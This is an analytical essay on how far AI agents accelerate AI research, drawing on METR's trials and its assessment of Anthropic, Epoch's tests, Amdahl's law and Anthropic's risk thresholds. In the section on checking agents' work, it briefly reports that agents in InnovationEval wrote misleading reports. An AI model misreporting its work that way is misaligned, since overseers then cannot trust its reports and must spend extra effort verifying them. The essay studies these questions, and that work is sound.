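The estimated time horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. If each hour were an equal unit of ability, the step between these two models would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Counting doublings avoids that conclusion, but it assumes that every doubling is an equal step, which Fithian's reanalysis contradicts.

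In item response theory, the units of θ are equal only because the model assumes a curve of a certain shape. A different curve might fit the data about as well and space the agents differently. Even if the shape is right, the units measure the odds of solving the test's tasks, and a steady rise in those odds need not mean a steady rise in research ability. Nobody has a theory of research ability that could define its units, as the theory of heat did for temperature.

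This objection is right about ability in general, but it is weaker against narrower claims. Dollars, hours and seconds have equal units, so an evaluator can report how much human work an agent saves without deciding how much cleverer it is than the previous agent. An evaluator can also check whether a unit stays roughly constant in practice, for example in the human work it represents. On the speedrun, METR estimated that each 1 per cent improvement cost about $200 of human work in the early months, when contestants mostly borrowed known techniques, and about $2,500 later. The later figure stayed fairly stable while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. Within that range, each 1 per cent improvement represents about the same human effort, though METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

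## From test scores to the automation of AI research

An agent that does $2,500 worth of human work on the speedrun is useful to anyone who wants a faster speedrun. Whether it brings the automation of AI research any closer depends on which criterion its score should predict. People who cite agents' scores in this argument usually have one of three questions in mind:

- Could the agent take over a researcher's job, with nobody filling the gaps?
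- How much more does a researcher get done with the agent's help?
- How much faster does a company, or the whole field, improve its models?

The answers can differ a lot. An agent that could never do a whole job by itself might still double its user's output. But if all of a company's researchers then have to wait for the same graphics processors, its models may improve hardly any faster. And if several companies speed up by discovering the same things separately, the field gains less than one would expect from their own figures.

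### When research is a product of skills

William Shockley, the physicist who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, wanted to know why a few people in a laboratory publish many times as much as their colleagues. In 1957 he proposed that a paper needs several things to go right. A scientist has to think of a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop, write it up, learn from criticism, submit the paper and persist with revisions. Output is then a product:

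output = F₁ × F₂ × … × F₈

Modest differences in skill can produce very large differences in output. Someone who is 50 per cent above average on all eight factors produces 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much as the average person.

If Shockley was right that the factors multiply, averaging an agent's scores on separate skills can be badly misleading. Suppose an agent is five times as good as a researcher on four of the factors and a fifth as good on the other four. The average of the eight ratios is 2.6, but their product is exactly 1. A suite that tested only the four strong factors would suggest that the agent was as productive as 625 researchers (5⁴). If the agent almost never recognises a worthwhile result, the product is close to zero however good the agent is at the rest.

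Shockley proposed the factors to explain the skew but didn't measure them separately. Other processes could produce the same skew, such as early success bringing money and assistants. The model also describes someone working alone, while a laboratory can have a person do the parts the agent does badly. Taken literally, the model implies that an agent paired with an average researcher who covered those four factors would be 625 times as productive as one researcher. Nobody has seen a gain like that, because the person's share of the work still takes time.

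### The part that people still do

Computer scientists have a formula for this, known as Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and an agent takes over a fraction f of the work and does it s times as fast. The rest still takes 1 − f, and the agent's part takes f/s, so:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If agents do 80 per cent of the work at ten times the speed, the project takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, a speed-up of about 3.6.

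| Share of work automated | Speed-up if agents are 10 times as fast | Speed-up if agents take no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

If agents can do the tasks that take up 80 per cent of research time, even infinitely fast agents would speed up research only fivefold, because the remaining tasks would take as long as before. Benchmarks mostly measure how well agents do the tasks they can already do, so a large rise in scores may barely change the overall speed of research.

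Time spent checking the agents' work reduces the speed-up further. If checking the automated 80 per cent takes people a quarter of the time they originally spent doing it, that adds back 20 per cent of the original total time, and the speed-up falls from 3.6 to 2.1. Agents that write misleading reports, like those in InnovationEval, would need at least that much checking.

The formula assumes that the mix of work stays the same, which it usually doesn't. When experiments become easy to code, researchers run some they would otherwise have skipped. These extra experiments have some value, though probably less than the ones researchers would have run anyway.

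### Speeding up one researcher

METR has tried to measure the second criterion directly. In its first trial, with data from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers worked on tasks in their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took about 20 per cent longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards still believed it had.

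METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a speed-up of 6 per cent across that sample. The speed-up was 12 per cent on tasks that developers had predicted would go much faster with AI, and 25 per cent for the developer who seemed to benefit most. But METR considered the trial's data unreliable because some developers refused to work without AI and others withheld tasks.

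Timing tasks has also become harder because some developers run several agents at once, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) discusses. If someone starts three agents at nine o'clock and finishes all three tasks at noon, it isn't clear whether each task took one hour or three. Besides its fixed-task pilot, METR has looked at alternatives such as analysing transcripts of people's work with agents. A sudden outage would be another good test, since nobody could choose which tasks it affected.

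Without trials, most estimates come from asking people. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median answer was that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, but METR (2026) gives reasons to doubt that the effect is that large. One is that developers in the 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI helped them.

Counting output avoids relying on people's impressions. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality.

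Kwa (2026) estimated what the eightfold figure might imply for research. He concludes that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents more than double a researcher's output in every standard economic model he tried. In one such model, output is code to the power a, multiplied by everything else to the power 1 − a. If a is one-third, eight times the code gives 8^(1/3), or twice the output, and if a is one-half, it gives 2.8 times. Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and the assumption about quality is easy to doubt, since AI models often write more code than a task needs.

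People also mean different things by a productivity multiple. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a strict definition, under which a fourfold gain means that Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff lost all AI assistance but did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The essay describes a gain that large as very unlikely. An engineer who reports being "four times as productive" may mean only that coding takes a quarter as long. If coding was half the job, the bottleneck formula gives an overall gain of 1.6 times.

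### Doing an employee's work

Epoch AI has come closer to testing whether models could replace employees. It gave six models 11 tasks based on its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, as employees do, and Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to people.

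In February, an Epoch researcher tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent of the marks. In the November round, Hong found that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra still fell short of the employee standard, although they had the two highest scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index.

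A mark of 65 per cent doesn't mean that the models did 65 per cent of the job, because an article with the right data, good charts and a wrong conclusion might earn two-thirds of the marks and still need rewriting. Even if staff could use every part that earned marks without checking it, and the remaining 35 per cent took 35 per cent of their usual time, they would finish about 2.9 times as fast. Epoch is also a small organisation that writes about AI and doesn't train frontier models, so the test covers planning and explaining research better than it covers the engineering that agents are best at.

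### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence about the third criterion comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 trying to work out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

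METR's team held about fifteen interviews and looked at internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and use of AI. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

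METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

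Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The bottleneck details matter a great deal because *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year.

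The hidden evidence may not settle the question either, because METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR's independence was also imperfect. It took no payment, but one team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during this period. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

As with other scales of AI ability, a one-point gain on the index may also not represent the same improvement at every level. If recent points were easier to gain, the scale itself produces some of the measured acceleration. METR also noted that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which could distort the figure.

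### What a doubling implies about researchers

If AI has doubled a company's rate of progress, it must have sped up the company's researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, and that AI has sped up only improvements to the methods.

Suppose computing power and better methods each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If computing power still contributes one, doubling the total to four requires three from methods, so they must improve three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product, so tripling that rate with no extra computing takes nine times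 the labour.

Cotra estimates four to nine times on these grounds, then raises the figure to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. She stresses that this estimate is very uncertain, but notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

The result depends heavily on the first number. With the same simple assumptions, and ignoring the easy ideas, METR's range gives:

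| Progress compared with the earlier rate | Improvement in methods | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

The bottom of METR's range would fit with Kwa's estimate and with agents that code well but need a lot of direction. A tenfold gain is harder to explain, because by the bottleneck formula agents would have to take over at least 90 per cent of researchers' work, even if they did it instantly.

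### Fast progress and failed research questions

Given the two rejected papers in the shadow evaluations and the small gains in InnovationEval, it is hard to see how agents like these could double the rate of progress at a leading company.

One possibility is that much AI research is like the eight-hour task. A laboratory that wants to lower a model's error, make training cheaper or raise a coding score already has a measure of success, and agents can test hundreds of changes against it. On the speedrun, shallow and moderate ideas produced most of the gain. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also fits this explanation. It found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers. It found none on a fourth measure, but had too little early data to be sure. If so, narrow tests predict a company's progress better than their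 poor coverage of research would suggest, at least while the progress people count is measurable.

People may also supply what the agents lack. Nobody was allowed to tell the TabPFN agent at hour 15 that it had given up too soon. In a company, a researcher who spent a few minutes looking at the results each morning might have told it to look for another kind of alarm. An evaluator could test this by repeating a shadow evaluation with half an hour of expert advice a day. If the papers then became acceptable, agents would be close to multiplying what researchers can do, though still far from replacing them.

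The models also differ, because companies use systems they haven't released, while evaluators mostly test released ones. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump in early 2026 and no lasting change in the rate. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But stronger models can't be the whole explanation, because METR's finding that AI couldn't yet make major contributions to training by itself covers Anthropic's internal work.

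Finally, the doubling may be an overestimate. Most of the puzzle would disappear if the true figure were 1.4, the estimate with all developers included, or if there were a problem with the index's units. Some forecasters had expected far less than a doubling. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

The first two explanations have the best support, and they are compatible: agents do the measurable work, and people decide what to measure. They make a substantial acceleration believable without full automation, but not a tenfold gain in labour, which would require choosing and checking to take up less than a tenth of the work. A figure somewhat below two, or a version of Cotra's model in which labour matters more than computing, would fit the evidence from agents better.

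### How companies turn evidence into decisions

Companies have to act before anyone resolves this. A company's safety framework sets a threshold, either a level of ability or a rate of progress, at which its models would pose a greater risk. The company then has to argue that its models are below that threshold or that its precautions are sufficient.

A low score on tests of routine engineering was once enough to rule out the automation of AI research, but a high score is much weaker evidence that AI research can be automated.

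By November 2025, Anthropic's models scored near the top of all its tests of AI research. *wunan's shortform*, a forum post, quotes a summary of what the company reported alongside those results. The median estimate among heavy users on its staff was that AI had doubled their productivity. The mean estimate was more than three times, so a few people must have given very high figures.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. It relied on internal tests, a staff survey and monitoring for signs of acceleration, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In its original review, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence was inadequate. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

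Even a perfect count of so few people would have shown little. If 16 employees all say that a model couldn't replace a researcher, up to 17 per cent of the staff could still believe that it could, at 95 per cent confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/16)). The survey also measured opinions, which METR's developer trial had already shown to be a poor guide. METR agreed that the risk was very low mainly because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and the lack of any public sign that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field.

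METR also objected that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it fully, and that Anthropic's argument overlooked this. The company's current policy, in force since July 2026, does have a threshold for acceleration. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic crosses it when two things hold:

1. Progress is, or the company expects it to be, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much.
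2. The cause is plausibly AI doing AI research and not, for example, faster growth in computing.

This is a better criterion than a test score because it concerns the outcome people worry about, but it is much harder to measure. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and that it was less confident than before because its tests had begun to saturate (Benzinga, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a more than twofold speedup plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators.

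METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic had told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thought it already had. The range of 1.3 to 3 includes the threshold of 2, so the evidence doesn't show which view is right. The outcome depends on whether Anthropic has to show that it is below the threshold or someone else has to show that it is above.

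Outside evaluators have had the same problem with individual models. In June 2026 METR gave Mythos 5 its 38 hardest software tasks and couldn't find an upper limit to the model's ability. Part of the evidence against full automation came from an open-ended research task, on which Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success and gave weight to the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

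METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September mostly using material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It used its own tests only as a supplement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rated the risk from automated research as low, because the model was well below the company's researchers in ability and its effect on progress was in line with existing trends. When METR (2026) assessed Opus 5.5 later that month, it asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing Opus 5.5.

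In its summary on Mythos 5.2, METR said that the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but that it was uncertain about this. METR made this judgment on 23 September, before finishing a longer assessment, to which it refers readers for a broader view. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. So as the tests have become saturated, independent judgments have come to depend more on what the company chooses to share.

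Anthropic still has a test of whether models can substitute for its researchers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives the scores from the August report as 62.8 per cent for the unreleased Model 2, 54.8 for Mythos Preview and 50.3 for the newer Mythos 5. METR, however, had found Mythos 5 generally better than an early version of Mythos Preview on hard software tasks. Either the substitution test is noisy or it measures something that software tasks don't, and the scores alone can't show which.

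Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the developers divide their computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators verify such figures. The share of work done by AI, which is f in the bottleneck formula, is easier to count than acceleration, but an 80 per cent share could mean a 3.6-fold or a 2.1-fold speed-up, depending on how long people spend checking the work.
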